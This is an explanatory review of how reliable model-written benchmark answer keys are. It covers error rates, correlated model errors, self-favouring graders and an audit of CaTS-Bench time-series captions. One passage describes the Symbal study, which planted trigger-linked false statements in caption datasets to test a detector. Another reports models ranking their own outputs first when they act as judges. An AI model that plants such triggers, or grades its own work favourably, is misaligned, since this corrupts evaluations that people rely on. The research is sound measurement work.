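# Human checks of machine-written benchmark answers: how reliable are semi-synthetic captions?

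## What machine-written reference answers are and what it means to verify them

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems, made up of a set of tasks and a rule for scoring a system's output. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks for language models and treats each one as a task and a metric that together stand in for some ability. Its example is GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. The ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer each problem briefly, and the metric is exact match, which gives a point only if the answer is the same as the one on file.

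A *reference answer* is the stored answer that a benchmark treats as correct when it scores a model. Researchers also call it the ground truth, the gold label or the answer key. These names can mislead, because a reference answer may be false. Nobody is likely to notice the error during scoring, because much benchmark scoring is automated. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, defines an evaluation as automated when no person directly judges the individual questions or problems. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% used exact match as at least part of their metric, 20.9% gave partial credit for near answers, 17.1% used a language model as a judge and 13.0% used human ratings.

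Exact match doesn't work for a paragraph of prose, since two good descriptions of the same thing rarely share their wording. Suppose a benchmark tests whether models can describe a series of numbers, and one item lists a shop's yearly bicycle sales from 2015 to 2020: 12, 15, 14, 18, 21 and 22. The reference answer is a caption that a model wrote: "Sales rose from 12 bicycles in 2015 to a peak of 22 in 2020, averaging 18 a year." A second model, the one being tested, writes: "Sales averaged 17 bicycles a year and climbed to 22 in 2020, despite a dip in 2017."

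A simple scorer looks for the reference's sales figures in the tested caption. It finds the 22 but not the 12 or the 18. Deducting a mark for the missing 12 is defensible if a good caption should give the starting value. Deducting one for the missing 18 is not defensible, because the six values add up to 102 and the tested model loses the mark for correctly giving the average as 17. Its remark about 2017 is also true but earns nothing because the reference has no matching remark.

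To find such mistakes, someone has to split the reference caption into *claims*, the individual statements that can be checked. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) adopts the definition of a fact as something "that can be objectively verified as true or false". The bicycle caption contains at least four claims: sales in 2015 were 12, sales rose over the period, the peak was 22 in 2020, and the average was 18. The third could be split into a value and a year, which would make five, so counting claims involves some convention. An *audit* checks reference answers against the underlying data or evidence to find out how many are wrong. Here it would find one false claim in four and one faulty caption out of one.

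### How machines come to supply the answers

People once wrote most answer keys, and they still write many of them. But in the review by Bean and colleagues, 31.2% of benchmarks contained material generated by language models, and 42.6% reused data from earlier benchmarks, often after a program had processed it. Machines can contribute to an answer key in several ways, each prone to different errors.

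The most direct way to produce a machine-written reference answer is to show a model an image or a video and ask for a description. In *PerceptionRubrics*, Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026) had three models describe each image independently, then compare, rank and rewrite the descriptions for at most two rounds. The team discarded any image on which the models failed to agree, and human experts checked the rest "only as final verifiers rather than creators". Agreement among the models removes errors that only one of them makes, but a person must still catch any detail that all three misread, in captions that average 770 words.

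A *semi-synthetic caption* is a description of real data written by a model that received both the data and facts about it. The model that writes it is the *oracle model*. Both terms follow Zhou, Yashwante and colleagues (2025) in *CaTS-Bench*, a benchmark for captions of time series (measurements in order of time). Its oracle saw precomputed statistics such as the mean, while the tested models had to work these out. "Oracle" refers to this extra information, and the model can still make mistakes. It can miscopy a correct mean or misdescribe a trend, which a list of means, minima and maxima only partly helps to describe. *VIGOR* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, similarly used GPT-5.4 to turn already annotated visual concepts into sentences.

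Sometimes a program, not a model, produces the labels by applying a rule. POPE, a test of whether models report objects that are not in a picture, asks questions of the form "Is there a dog in the image?" Its answers come from MSCOCO, an older image collection with annotations for 80 classes of object. Neuhaus and Hein (2025) explain in *RePOPE* that an annotated object yields a "yes" and an object without an annotation can yield a "no". The rule is sensible, but any object that an MSCOCO annotator missed can produce a false "no".

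Programs that calculate answers have the same weakness. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examines a set of tax problems in the benchmark RuleArena. The instructions set a floor of zero on one amount, but the program that computed the final answers left it out. Applying the floor changed 27 of 300 reference answers (9%). Unlike a language model's errors, errors of this kind come in batches, and one repair can remove the whole batch. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces faulty labels both to mechanical labelling rules and to errors that later benchmarks copied unchanged from their source datasets.

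Finally, a model can write a draft for people to correct or rewrite. IcelandicQA's question-and-answer pairs were made this way, according to *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), and so was a later set of CaTS-Bench captions. "Human-revised" can mean anything from changing a digit to writing a new text around the old numbers. Revision does not guarantee valid answers, since the Icelandic audit still found validity errors in the corrected pairs.

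### Wrong, incomplete, or without a single right answer

The average of 18 in the bicycle caption is wrong, and replacing it with 17 fixes the error. Omitting the 2017 dip is a different kind of fault, because the caption would be *incomplete* even if everything in it were true. This matters if the scorer ignores true statements that aren't in the reference or counts them as mistakes. If the item had instead asked, "Did sales grow steadily?", both "yes" and "no" would be reasonable, since sales rose in four of the five year-to-year steps and fell in one. Editing the reference answer wouldn't fix this ambiguity. The question would have to be reworded or dropped, or both answers accepted.

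Incompleteness is the easiest of these to overlook, because checking claims one by one does not reveal it. *FActScore* (2023), an early method for splitting long texts into small facts and checking each against a source, measures precision, the share of stated facts that are true. It does not measure recall, the share of relevant facts that the text states, so a writer can raise the score by saying less. An audit of captions has the same weakness, since a caption that reads only "Sales rose" would pass if sales did rise. In some fields omissions are the main problem. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) compares the labels of image datasets with fresh annotations and finds that most label errors are objects nobody had annotated, while few are objects with the wrong class name.

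Ambiguous answers need their own category because they change the error count so much. Two people re-labelled all 500 POPE images for Neuhaus and Hein, choosing by consensus between "yes", "no" and "ambiguous". Among the questions with the official answer "yes", 9.3% had a wrong label, such as a scooter counted as a motorcycle or parsley counted as broccoli, and another 13.8% were ambiguous. Among the "no" questions, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous. One ambiguous case is whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. MSCOCO's annotators were inconsistent about this, and neither answer is clearly wrong. The share of bad "yes" answers is therefore 9.3% if only wrong labels count, and 23.1% if ambiguous ones count too.

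Correcting the labels can greatly change how many errors are counted against a system. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a method for answering questions about images, and 234 of the answers the method gave after a single view were wrong under POPE's original labels. Under the corrected labels, 137 of these were right and 56, fewer than a quarter, were still wrong. The other 41 were answers to questions that Neuhaus and Hein had removed as ambiguous.

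Grading faults can also make scores unfair, even when the reference answer is correct. Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a problem whose answer is "$4.00" and a grading program that accepts only "4", so a model that answers correctly gets no point. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) lists grading issues separately from incorrect keys and ambiguous questions. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) separates model errors, grader errors and benchmark errors, and counts both false reference solutions and ambiguous problems as benchmark errors. An audit of reference answers alone will not find grading faults, because they show up only in how the tested models' responses were graded.

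### Verifying, annotating, and judging style

A person can check a label by *verification* or *annotation*. In verification, the checker sees the label and decides whether it is true. In annotation, the checker sees only the material and decides what the label should be, and that answer is then compared with the existing label. *VidOmni-Bench* (2026), a test of video understanding, used verification. Five annotators marked each sentence of 2,500 model-written video captions as correct, incorrect or unknown, and the majority decided. Neuhaus and Hein's re-labelling of POPE was annotation, because it assigned each image a new answer.

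Verifying a model's answers is quicker than producing them from scratch. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators first reviewed a model's sentiment and emotion labels on 40 text fragments. Agreement was between 70% and 80%, both between the annotators and with the model. When the researchers then hid the model's labels, agreement fell slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so they showed the labels again for another 160 fragments.

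Whether that saving is harmless depends on the kind of label. Anyone can check whether 18 is the average of six numbers by calculating it, and seeing "18" first should make little difference to a checker who does the calculation. Whether a passage conveys sadness is a matter of impression, and the annotators in this experiment had no formal definitions, so seeing a label may well influence their judgment. A reviewer's approval is then weaker evidence than two people reaching the same label separately. Even for arithmetic, verification has the further limit that it directs attention to what the caption contains. Someone describing the bicycle sales from scratch might well mention 2017, but someone checking the four claims has no reason to.

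Both activities concern whether a caption is true, which is separate from how well it reads. "Averaging 18 a year" is natural English whether or not the figure is right. Studies of whether a text is fluent, or whether a person wrote it, are legitimate, but good results in them should not increase confidence in a caption's numbers. *VIGOR*'s evaluators scored its captions separately for fluency and for faithfulness to the annotated concepts. Zhou and colleagues also checked factual claims separately from a study in which participants guessed whether a human or an AI had written each caption.

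### Samples, intervals and agreement

Few auditors can check every item, so most check some and generalise. This works if the items form a *random sample*, meaning they are picked by chance and every item is equally likely to be picked (more elaborate designs use known but unequal chances). *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, draws 1,000 questions uniformly from larger datasets so that its figures are unbiased estimates for the full datasets.

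A *targeted sample* consists of items that look suspicious, so its error rate applies only to such items. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) flagged questions in cybersecurity benchmarks where most models disagreed with the answer key. An automated verifier with search access examined 998 of these questions and confirmed 238 label errors, or 23.8%. The researchers point out that this figure is the precision of their flagging procedure, and that the error rate across the benchmarks could be far lower.

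Even a random sample can differ from the full collection by chance, and a *95% interval* gives a range for the true value that allows for this. If an auditor draws 100 captions at random from a very large collection and finds 95 correct, Wilson's method, a standard one, gives an interval from 88.8% to 97.8%. If the auditor had checked 1,000 and found 950 correct, the estimate would still be 95%, but the interval would narrow to 93.5% to 96.2%. The "95%" means that over many repeated samples, about 95 in 100 intervals made this way would contain the true share. The interval accounts only for chance in which captions were drawn. If the sample was targeted, or the auditor cannot tell a right caption from a wrong one, the true value may lie well outside it.

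*Inter-annotator agreement*, the rate at which independent checkers reach the same verdict, is a partial check on the auditor. The raw percentage can be misleadingly high when one verdict is much more common than the other. Two checkers who each approve 95% of captions at random, without reading them, will agree 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

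Kappa can also compare a person with a machine. In one experiment of *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models judge their own abilities, a human auditor agreed with the automated labels on 86.0% of 50 items. Kappa was 0.701, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 53% agreement. Three experts who reviewed annotations for *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) agreed 92.6% of the time. Their score of 0.853 uses a variant of kappa that assumes 50% agreement by chance and is designed for cases where most verdicts are the same. None of these statistics directly measures whether an answer is correct, since two checkers who both forget to add up the bicycle sales will agree on the wrong answer, 18.

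## Why model-written answer keys need checking by people

One reason to let models write answer keys is that they cost much less than experts. *JudgeLM* (2023) puts the cost of 100,000 GPT-4 judgments at about $4,000, or four cents each. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) worked with business and finance experts to write 160 test questions with answers, and each question took about an hour. Writing a question is harder than judging a reply, but that hardly accounts for the difference in cost.

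People also write tests slowly, and may be unable to write some at all. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, note that models saturate a leaderboard within months of its release, and that a human-made test may not be feasible for languages with little labelled data. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, add that human ability limits how hard a human-written test can be. Models also cannot have memorised newly written questions, whereas *Silencer* found statistical signs that two of its seven models had already seen the human-written maths benchmark MATH, and that four had seen MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style benchmark.

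People are not especially consistent either. Krumdick and colleagues had three analysts, who could see the right answer, grade each of 1,200 model responses as correct, incorrect or "not sure". All three agreed in only 54% of cases, and in 13% they reached no usable verdict. A single model with a single instruction may well apply one convention, even a poor one, more consistently than a changing group of annotators.

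The best argument for semi-synthetic captions is that the oracle model receives the mean, which the tested models must work out. The answer key can therefore be right even if the oracle is no better than they are at reading a time series. A person estimating the mean from a chart would probably be less accurate.

The counterargument is that models make mistakes when they label, and that these mistakes follow patterns and carry over into whatever people build on the labels. When an answer key is wrong, right answers are marked as wrong.

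### Mistakes, and the patterns in them

Models make mistakes when they write answer keys. MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversational ability, came with reference answers by GPT-4 for its maths and reasoning questions. Krumdick and colleagues checked all 40 and found 15 (37.5%) wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3), which is 3. GPT-4 chose the right formula but dropped a minus sign, got an area of 0 and concluded that the three points lie on a line. In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, seven models wrote maths questions together with the answers, and on average 87.7% of the answers were right, with a range from 81.9% to 92.7%. These figures are approximate because another model marked the answers.

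These were older models working unaided, so the expected error rate is now lower, perhaps much lower. A current model would probably not drop that minus sign, and an oracle given the area along with the corners would have nothing to calculate. But supplied facts help only with the claims they cover, and an oracle given a list of statistics still has to describe the trend itself.

A benchmark could still be useful with a few remaining mistakes if they were random. In *Symbal*, Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues (2026) study non-random mistakes they call *systematic misalignments*, in which a false statement recurs in model-written image captions alongside a particular feature of the image. In their medical example, a model tends to wrongly report an enlarged heart when the X-ray shows a pacemaker. The model probably links the two because they often occur together in real patients, and that also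 makes the false report look plausible to a reader.

Nobody has a full list of such errors in real captions, so the researchers planted some. They started with photographs and chest X-rays that had human-written text, then chose a false statement and a trigger. For example, the text might mention a car that isn't there when the picture contains a bowl. They inserted the statement so that it was weakly, moderately or strongly correlated with the trigger. This produced 420 datasets, 360 of photographs and 60 of X-rays, with 1.7 million image-text pairs in total.

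Their detection method, also called Symbal, groups similar sentences from all the captions, has a model score how badly each group fits its images, and names the worst group. It then sorts the images for those sentences in the same way to find the trigger. With five guesses for each part, the method found both in 63.8% of the datasets. The best general-purpose model, given a sample of the data and asked directly, found both in 17.1%. On X-rays, Symbal's rate fell to 28.3% when it had no human-written report to compare with, so an automated search can easily miss a pattern in a field where the pattern may do real harm.

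Varma and colleagues then looked at captions with nothing planted in them. Llava1.5-7B, a small open model, was 13.5 times as likely to mention a nonexistent television when the picture contained a desk, and the larger Llava1.5-13B showed nearly the same pattern. In 10,000 captions from ShareGPT4V, a common training dataset, false mentions of a printer were 121 times as likely when the picture showed a computer monitor, and false mentions of a white tablecloth were 17.2 times as likely when it showed a table.

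These figures are ratios, and even a rare error can have a large ratio. The tablecloth result is also less striking than it looks, since a captioner has little reason to mention a tablecloth when there is no table. Models did the counting here too, but in one check of 215 pictures with buses, a human reader looking for falsely reported handbags agreed with the model in 96.3% of cases (kappa 0.86).

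Different models often make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random picks. Pairs of more accurate models agreed more often. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that, on average, 87% of the models that failed a test question chose the same wrong option. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 models missed. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same one of nine wrong options.

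Some of this agreement may occur because the models are right and the answer key is wrong. If 37 models all contradict a key, there is reason to suspect an error in it, which is why Berriche and colleagues used such disagreement to look for faulty labels. These figures therefore probably overstate how often models share real mistakes, though a great many keys would have to be wrong to bring 60% down to 33%.

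Yuan and colleagues mixed models so that the quirks of one would cancel those of another. In their system, each model receives the other models' answers before it chooses a label, the models reword one another's questions, and the final benchmark draws more heavily on models whose results match those of the pool. A model's advantage on its own benchmark fell from 0.113 to 0.009, on a scale where 1 is the average score of a reference group. But the share of correct labels rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%, so most of the wrong labels remained.

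Majority voting can be less accurate than a single good model. In the Colombian test, a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best model alone got 90.5%. The vote fell short even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

### How a wrong label travels

In *Omni-R1*, Rouditchenko, Bhati and colleagues (2025) needed questions about sound clips to train a model that takes audio as input. The model Qwen-2 Audio had already captioned the clips, and the researchers used ChatGPT to turn the captions into multiple-choice questions with one correct and three incorrect options. They reviewed the results and found the quality reasonable, but noticed that the captions sometimes described music that was not in the clip. ChatGPT received only the captions, so its questions could ask about that music.

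Such a question might ask which instrument is playing in a clip that contains only traffic. It reads well and has a recorded answer, but none of its options is right. An auditor who compared it only with the caption would approve it, because the two agree, so someone has to listen to the clip to find the error.

None of this seems to have mattered much for training. On the same 40,000 clips, training with ChatGPT's questions led to a score of 69.9% on the smaller test set of MMAU, an audio benchmark, compared with 68.6% for human-written questions. On the larger test set, the scores were 71.2% and 70.8%. This is good evidence that errors in labels don't always ruin what people build on them.

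It also has a partial explanation. When Rouditchenko and colleagues trained the same model on written science questions without audio, its score on the smaller set rose from 65.9% to 68.2%. Much of the gain evidently came from better reasoning about text, which questions about imaginary music can train as well as any others.

Cheap, weak labels can be the best choice when the budget is small. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) assumes that a good training label costs $1 and a weak one $0.10. It was best to buy only weak labels with budgets of up to $64, and only good ones with budgets above $1,024.

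Errors matter more in a test set than in a training set, for two reasons. A training example has a small effect that many other examples can outweigh, while the answer to a test item alone determines whether a model gets the point. Also, Rouditchenko and colleagues could tell that their imperfect training questions had helped because they could measure the results on MMAU. If MMAU's own answers were wrong, there would be no further answer key to reveal the errors.

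Something similar happens when researchers evaluate automated graders. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), people scored the quality of 15 collections of code, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled another 39. The paper concedes that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with a model's labels. When the grader and the labelling model make the same mistake, it counts as agreement and raises the figure.

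### What a wrong key does to a score

Let *a* be a model's true accuracy, *e* the share of items whose key is wrong, and *m* the chance that a wrong answer matches a wrong key. Each item has four possible cases.

| | Key right (share 1 − *e*) | Key wrong (share *e*) |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (share *a*) | point | no point |
| Model wrong (share 1 − *a*) | no point | point with chance *m* |

Suppose that the model's errors and the key's errors are independent, so that the model is no more likely to fail where the key is wrong than elsewhere. The shares then multiply, and adding the two cells that can earn a point gives

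observed accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*em*.

With 10% of keys wrong, a model that is right 95% of the time and never matches a wrong key scores 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. Of the ten points it loses on questions with wrong keys, 9.5 are for correct answers. If the model's wrong answers always matched the wrong keys (*m* = 1), its score would rise by only 0.05 × 0.10, or half a percentage point, because the model is rarely wrong.

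On these assumptions, wrong keys lower scores but don't reorder models. A second model with a true accuracy of 90% would score 81%, still behind the first. For any fixed *m*, the score rises with true accuracy as long as fewer than half the keys are wrong. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) make the general point in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a bias of the same size for every model leaves the ranking intact. If the assumptions hold, someone who uses a benchmark only to find out which model is better might reasonably not worry about wrong keys.

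The formula can fail when a model's errors are not independent of the key's. Suppose a model is right on exactly the 90% of items where the key is right, and gives the key's own wrong answer on the other 10%. It scores 100%, whereas the formula predicts 82% even with *m* at 1. The 18-point gap arises entirely because the model's errors fall on the same items as the key's. This model is truly five points worse than the one that scored 85.5%, but it appears 14.5 points better.

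To allow for such overlap, let *h* be the model's accuracy on the wrongly keyed items alone. On those items it deserves a share *h* of the points and receives (1 − *h*)*m*, so its score is off by

observed accuracy − true accuracy = *e*[(1 − *h*)*m* − *h*].

For the honest model, *h* is 0.95 and *m* is 0, so the error is −9.5 points. For the model that repeats the key's mistakes, *h* is 0 and *m* is 1, so the error is +10 points. The error is at most *e* in either direction, so two models whose true scores differ by more than 2*e* are always ranked correctly. Dorner and colleagues prove a matching bound for how often a machine's scoring agrees with the truth. Since leading models tend to differ by only a few percentage points, they conclude that, without further assumptions, agreement would have to exceed 99% for every tested model to guarantee the right order. This is the worst case, and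 most benchmarks will do better, but it is difficult to know which ones.

Results from Krumdick and colleagues suggest that even a capable model, acting as grader, does not reliably notice and ignore a wrong key. On questions that GPT-4o could not answer itself, its agreement with human graders was 0.24 with its own reference answers and 0.67 with human-written ones (1 would be perfect). Qwen 2.5 7B, a much weaker grader, agreed with people better when given human-written references than GPT-4o did when given model-written ones.

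### When the oracle or its relatives take the test

The model that repeats the key's errors is an extreme case, but the model that wrote the key comes close to it, and models from the same company may too. Kim and colleagues tested this by using the answers of each provider's most accurate model as the key for all the other models. Every key inflated the scores of weaker models, which got points for sharing its mistakes, and the effect was strongest for models from the same provider. Models more accurate than the one that wrote the key got no credit for correct answers where the key was wrong.

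Dorner and colleagues show that errors in a model-written answer key can exactly reverse a ranking of models. This happens when a test has only two possible answers, such as yes and no, and the models being ranked are right wherever the labelling model is right, and sometimes where it is wrong. Each time a model correctly answers a question that the labeller got wrong, it disagrees with the key and loses a point. If 10% of the key's answers are wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 92% scores 98%, and a model with a true accuracy of 98% scores 92%.

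In one real case, scoring the ten leading models against answers from Llama 3 70B, which is right 79% of the time on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, badly scrambled their ranking but did not reverse it.

Yuan and colleagues measured how much a model gains from having written the key. Seven models did better, relative to a group of reference models, on benchmarks they had written than on human-written ones, by 0.103 in maths and 0.058 in language understanding. To find out why, the researchers had each model label human-written questions and then scored it against its own labels. They attribute 67% of the advantage in maths, and 80% in language, to wrong labels that the model repeated when it took the test. The rest came from the choice of subjects and the wording.

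They also give a short proof of why this happens. A model may give different answers when asked the same question twice, each with some probability. Averaged over a group of models, a model is at least as likely to match its own label as that of a model drawn at random from the group. The difference in probability is half the average squared distance between the models' answer probabilities, so it is zero only if those probabilities are the same for every model.

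With semi-synthetic captions, the oracle has facts when it writes the key that it lacks when it takes the test, so some of its errors are more likely to recur than others. If it miscopied a mean while writing, it is unlikely to produce the same wrong number later, and *m* for such slips should be close to zero. But if it called a flat series "rising", it may well do so again when it sees the same numbers. Two keys with the same error rate can therefore favour the oracle to very different degrees, and an audit that only counts errors will not show the difference.

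A benchmark's makers could leave the oracle and its relatives out of the ranking, or at least list them separately, but the relatives may be harder to identify than the oracle. Kim and colleagues found that two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer in 97% of the cases where both were wrong. The figure was 99.87% for a Google model and a model from the company Writer, and the researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two.

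Even an error-free answer key would not make the comparison between models entirely fair. Xu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, and then grade all three models' translations into English. Each model ranked itself first overall, even though there were no reference translations that could contain errors. Text in a model's own style was easier for it to translate, and each model graded its own translations more generously. Checking the facts in a key would miss both effects. The researchers did find such tests reliable when the models differ greatly in quality, as when a leading model tests much weaker open ones.

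Researchers can reduce the amount of human checking with a statistical correction. People label a small random sample, and the researchers measure how far the machine-made key distorts a model's score on that sample, then subtract the distortion from the model's score on the full set. This works whatever pattern the errors follow. But Dorner and colleagues prove that when the labelling model is no more accurate than the model under test, no such method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, so an evaluation that would have needed 1,000 still needs at least 500.

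An oracle with exact facts may escape this limit, because it may be more accurate than any model it helps to test. We could then learn a lot from a modest human sample. Whether the oracle is more accurate depends on how often its captions are wrong. A few lines of code can check a caption that states a mean. But if the caption describes a trend, or music in a sound clip, a person has to look or listen, because a second model may make the same mistake as the first.

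## The CaTS-Bench captions: how they were written and checked

One CaTS-Bench caption describes trains crossing the US border at Van Buren, a small port in Maine. According to the caption, monthly crossings generally increased from December 2019 to December 2022, averaged 39.4 compared with an all-time mean of 30.85, and peaked at 59 in October 2022. Most captions in the benchmark also give a few statistics, a trend and a comparison with a longer record.

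### From dataset to caption

Zhou and colleagues started with 11 public datasets of real measurements, including hourly air pollution in Indian cities, monthly traffic at US border crossings, crime in Los Angeles, COVID-19 cases, weekly sales at Walmart stores and yearly farm productivity by country. Each dataset holds a long series for every city, country or shop. The researchers used the first 80% of each dataset for training and the last 20% for testing. They then cut windows of random length, usually 5 to 150 values, from both parts. This produced about 16,000 training windows and 4,005 test windows.

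Gemini 2.0 Flash, a now outdated Google model, wrote a caption for each window. It received the numbers, a description of what they measured, and the mean, standard deviation (a measure of spread), minimum and maximum for both the window and the whole record of that place or product. The model therefore didn't have to calculate averages, but it did have to find the dates of peaks and dips, work out percentages and choose words for the trend.

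The instructions for the crime data limit the caption to one paragraph of at most four sentences. Two of the instructions conflict. The first is "Do not add any extra information beyond what is given," and the second is to compare the trends "to global or regional norms" and explain whether they follow expected seasonal patterns. The prompt gives statistics for only one town and nothing on seasons, so a model has to use its prior assumptions about crime to make the comparison, which the first instruction forbids.

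One caption describes COVID-19 cases in Luxembourg over 11 days in autumn 2023. It gives the case figures, then ends with the remark that the trend follows no seasonal pattern, since case numbers "are known to fluctuate unpredictably", a claim that 11 days of data cannot support.

The oracle's extra information also causes a problem when its captions are true. The reference captions often quote the all-time mean, which tested models can't calculate because they never see the data outside the window. One caption about farm productivity in Malawi compares the period with a historical mean of 61.88. The benchmark's numeric score checks whether each number in the reference, except dates, has a match within 5% in the tested caption, so a model can earn credit for 61.88 only by luck or from memory.

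After fine-tuning on the training captions, the small open model LLaVA did give a historical mean for Malawi, 94.84. It had learned that such captions contain this figure but had no way to determine its value. Zhou and colleagues explain that a model gets a lower training loss by guessing a number where one is expected than by leaving it out.

### The manual check

To find out how often the captions were wrong, Zhou and colleagues searched them for keywords, such as words for averages, extremes, increases and plateaus. They extracted the claim around each keyword, looked up the true value, and put the two side by side in verification sheets to compare by hand. Whatever the units, they counted a number as exact if it was within 0.05 of the true value, near if it was within 0.1, and incorrect otherwise. A trend claim had to match the actual trend in the series.

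The results cover 13 kinds of claim. "All-time" claims concern the whole record of a place or product. The last column shows the number of claims multiplied by the reported share of errors.

| Kind of claim | Claims checked | Reported accuracy | Implied errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 570 | 98.0% | 11.4 |
| Minimum or dip | 310 | 99.4% | 1.9 |
| Standard deviation | 123 | 100% | 0 |
| Maximum or peak | 217 | 99.4% | 1.3 |
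| Upward trend | 467 | 98.0% | 9.3 |
| Downward trend | 328 | 99.7% | 1.0 |
| Stability | 45 | 97.0% | 1.4 |
| Fluctuation | 87 | 97.4% | 2.3 |
| All-time mean | 435 | 98.0% | 8.7 |
| All-time standard deviation | 26 | 100% | 0 |
| All-time maximum | 95 | 99.4% | 0.6 |
| All-time minimum | 12 | 100% | 0 |
| Comparison with norms | 164 | 98.0% | 3.3 |
| Total | 2,879 | 98.6% | 41.0 |

Zhou and colleagues write that they checked about 2,900 captions, or 72.5% of the test set. But their table counts occurrences of claims, and one caption can contain several. The Van Buren caption, for example, includes claims about an upward trend, a mean, an all-time mean and a maximum.

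The researchers' separate count of words in the captions supports this reading. Of the 4,005 test captions, 3,930 contain a word such as "mean" or "average", so any 2,879 captions would include at least 2,804 with such a word. The table has only 1,005 claims about means, including all-time ones. The researchers evidently checked 2,879 claims from a smaller, unknown number of captions, so the share of claims found correct is not the share of captions that are correct. They don't explain how they chose these claims from the test set, how many people checked them, or how often the checkers agreed.

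The arithmetic of the total holds up. Weighting each rate by its number of claims gives about 2,838 correct claims and 41 wrong ones, which is 98.6%. (A plain average of the 13 rates would be 98.8%.)

Eight of the 13 rates can't be exact, though. Getting 43 of the 45 stability claims right would give 95.6%, and getting 44 right would give 97.8%, so no whole number of claims gives 97.0%. The rates for fluctuation and for both kinds of maximum are impossible for the same reason. The researchers may have pooled the two kinds of maximum, since two errors among the 312 claims in both groups would give 99.4%. The four rates of 98.0% can't be exact either, but they may be whole percentages with a zero added. Corrections of this size would barely change the total.

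More importantly, the table does not separate exact claims from near ones. The 98.6% presumably includes both, so readers cannot tell whether nearly all the numbers were exact or many were only near.

About 29 of the 41 errors concern window means, all-time means and upward trends. The errors in the means are surprising because the oracle's prompt included both means, and it only needed to copy them. It may sometimes have copied the wrong one. About nine of the 467 upward claims were wrong, compared with only one of the 328 downward claims. With so few errors, this difference may well be due to chance rather than a tendency to call series "rising" that tested models might share.

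### What the keywords miss

The check has no separate category for dates, percentages, or causes and explanations. Some of the sample captions that Zhou and colleagues print contain errors of these kinds, which anyone can confirm from the numbers printed beside them. The samples are too few to give an error rate, and the researchers did not pick them at random, but they show that a keyword check can miss such errors.

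The Van Buren caption gives the correct mean (39.4), all-time mean (30.85) and peak (59), so a checker who looked up those three numbers would approve them. But the caption wrongly dates the peak to October. The series ends in November 2022 and has four more monthly values after the 59, so the peak came in July at the latest. The caption also puts the end of the period in December, a month late.

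A caption about farm productivity in India says that the index rose from 83.65 in 2008 to 109.67 in 2017, "a 35% increase from the initial value". The increase is 31%. The writer, whether model or human editor, probably calculated it from the 2009 low of 81.28, which gives 35%. All the index values in the caption are correct.

Another weakness is that the check compares captions with the same metadata the oracle worked from. If the metadata is wrong, the caption and the verification sheet will agree. One sample of Walmart sales is labelled as weekly and spans 118 weeks, from 28 May 2010 to 31 August 2012, but has only 13 values.

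A program probably sorted the dates as text, with the day first, so that 28-05-2010 came directly before 28-09-2012. The series would then jump from May 2010 to September 2012 and back to October 2011. The source data have one value for each Friday from February 2010 to October 2012, and in text order, exactly 13 of those Fridays run from the sample's first date to its last.

The mean, minimum and maximum in the caption are correct, because sorting does not change them. But the claim that sales "remained relatively stable during this specific timeframe" describes a timeframe that does not exist. If the program treated the other Walmart windows in the same way, all 109 of them in the test set have this fault. To catch it, a checker would have to notice that 13 weeks do not fill two years, and a sheet of means and maxima would not prompt anyone to count the weeks.

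### Tests of the oracle, its style and its wording

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the metadata made the captions more accurate. They found that 49 of 50 captions written with it were correct, compared with 5 of 50 written without it. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, and it is the best evidence for the semi-synthetic method.

The benchmark's results support this. When Gemini 2.0 Flash was tested without the statistics, only 65.1% of the means it gave were within 5% of the true value. It did much better on maxima (98.5%) and minima (91.7%), probably because finding the largest or smallest number in a list takes no arithmetic.

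But the metadata did not include the dates of peaks or the percentage changes, so the oracle had to work them out. The manual check had no category for either.

In another study, on style, 35 participants each read 11 captions, about half written by people and half by Gemini, and tried to tell which were which. They were right 41.1% of the time. Zhou and colleagues call this essentially random and conclude that Gemini's captions are indistinguishable from human ones.

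The figure is somewhat lower than guessing would be expected to produce. With 385 independent guesses, a score outside 45% to 55% would be unusual. People who consistently mistake machine text for human text can tell the two apart, even though they label them wrongly. But the judgments may not have been independent. If everyone read the same 11 captions, two or three misleading ones could have lowered the score. The result also concerns only the captions' style, not whether they are true.

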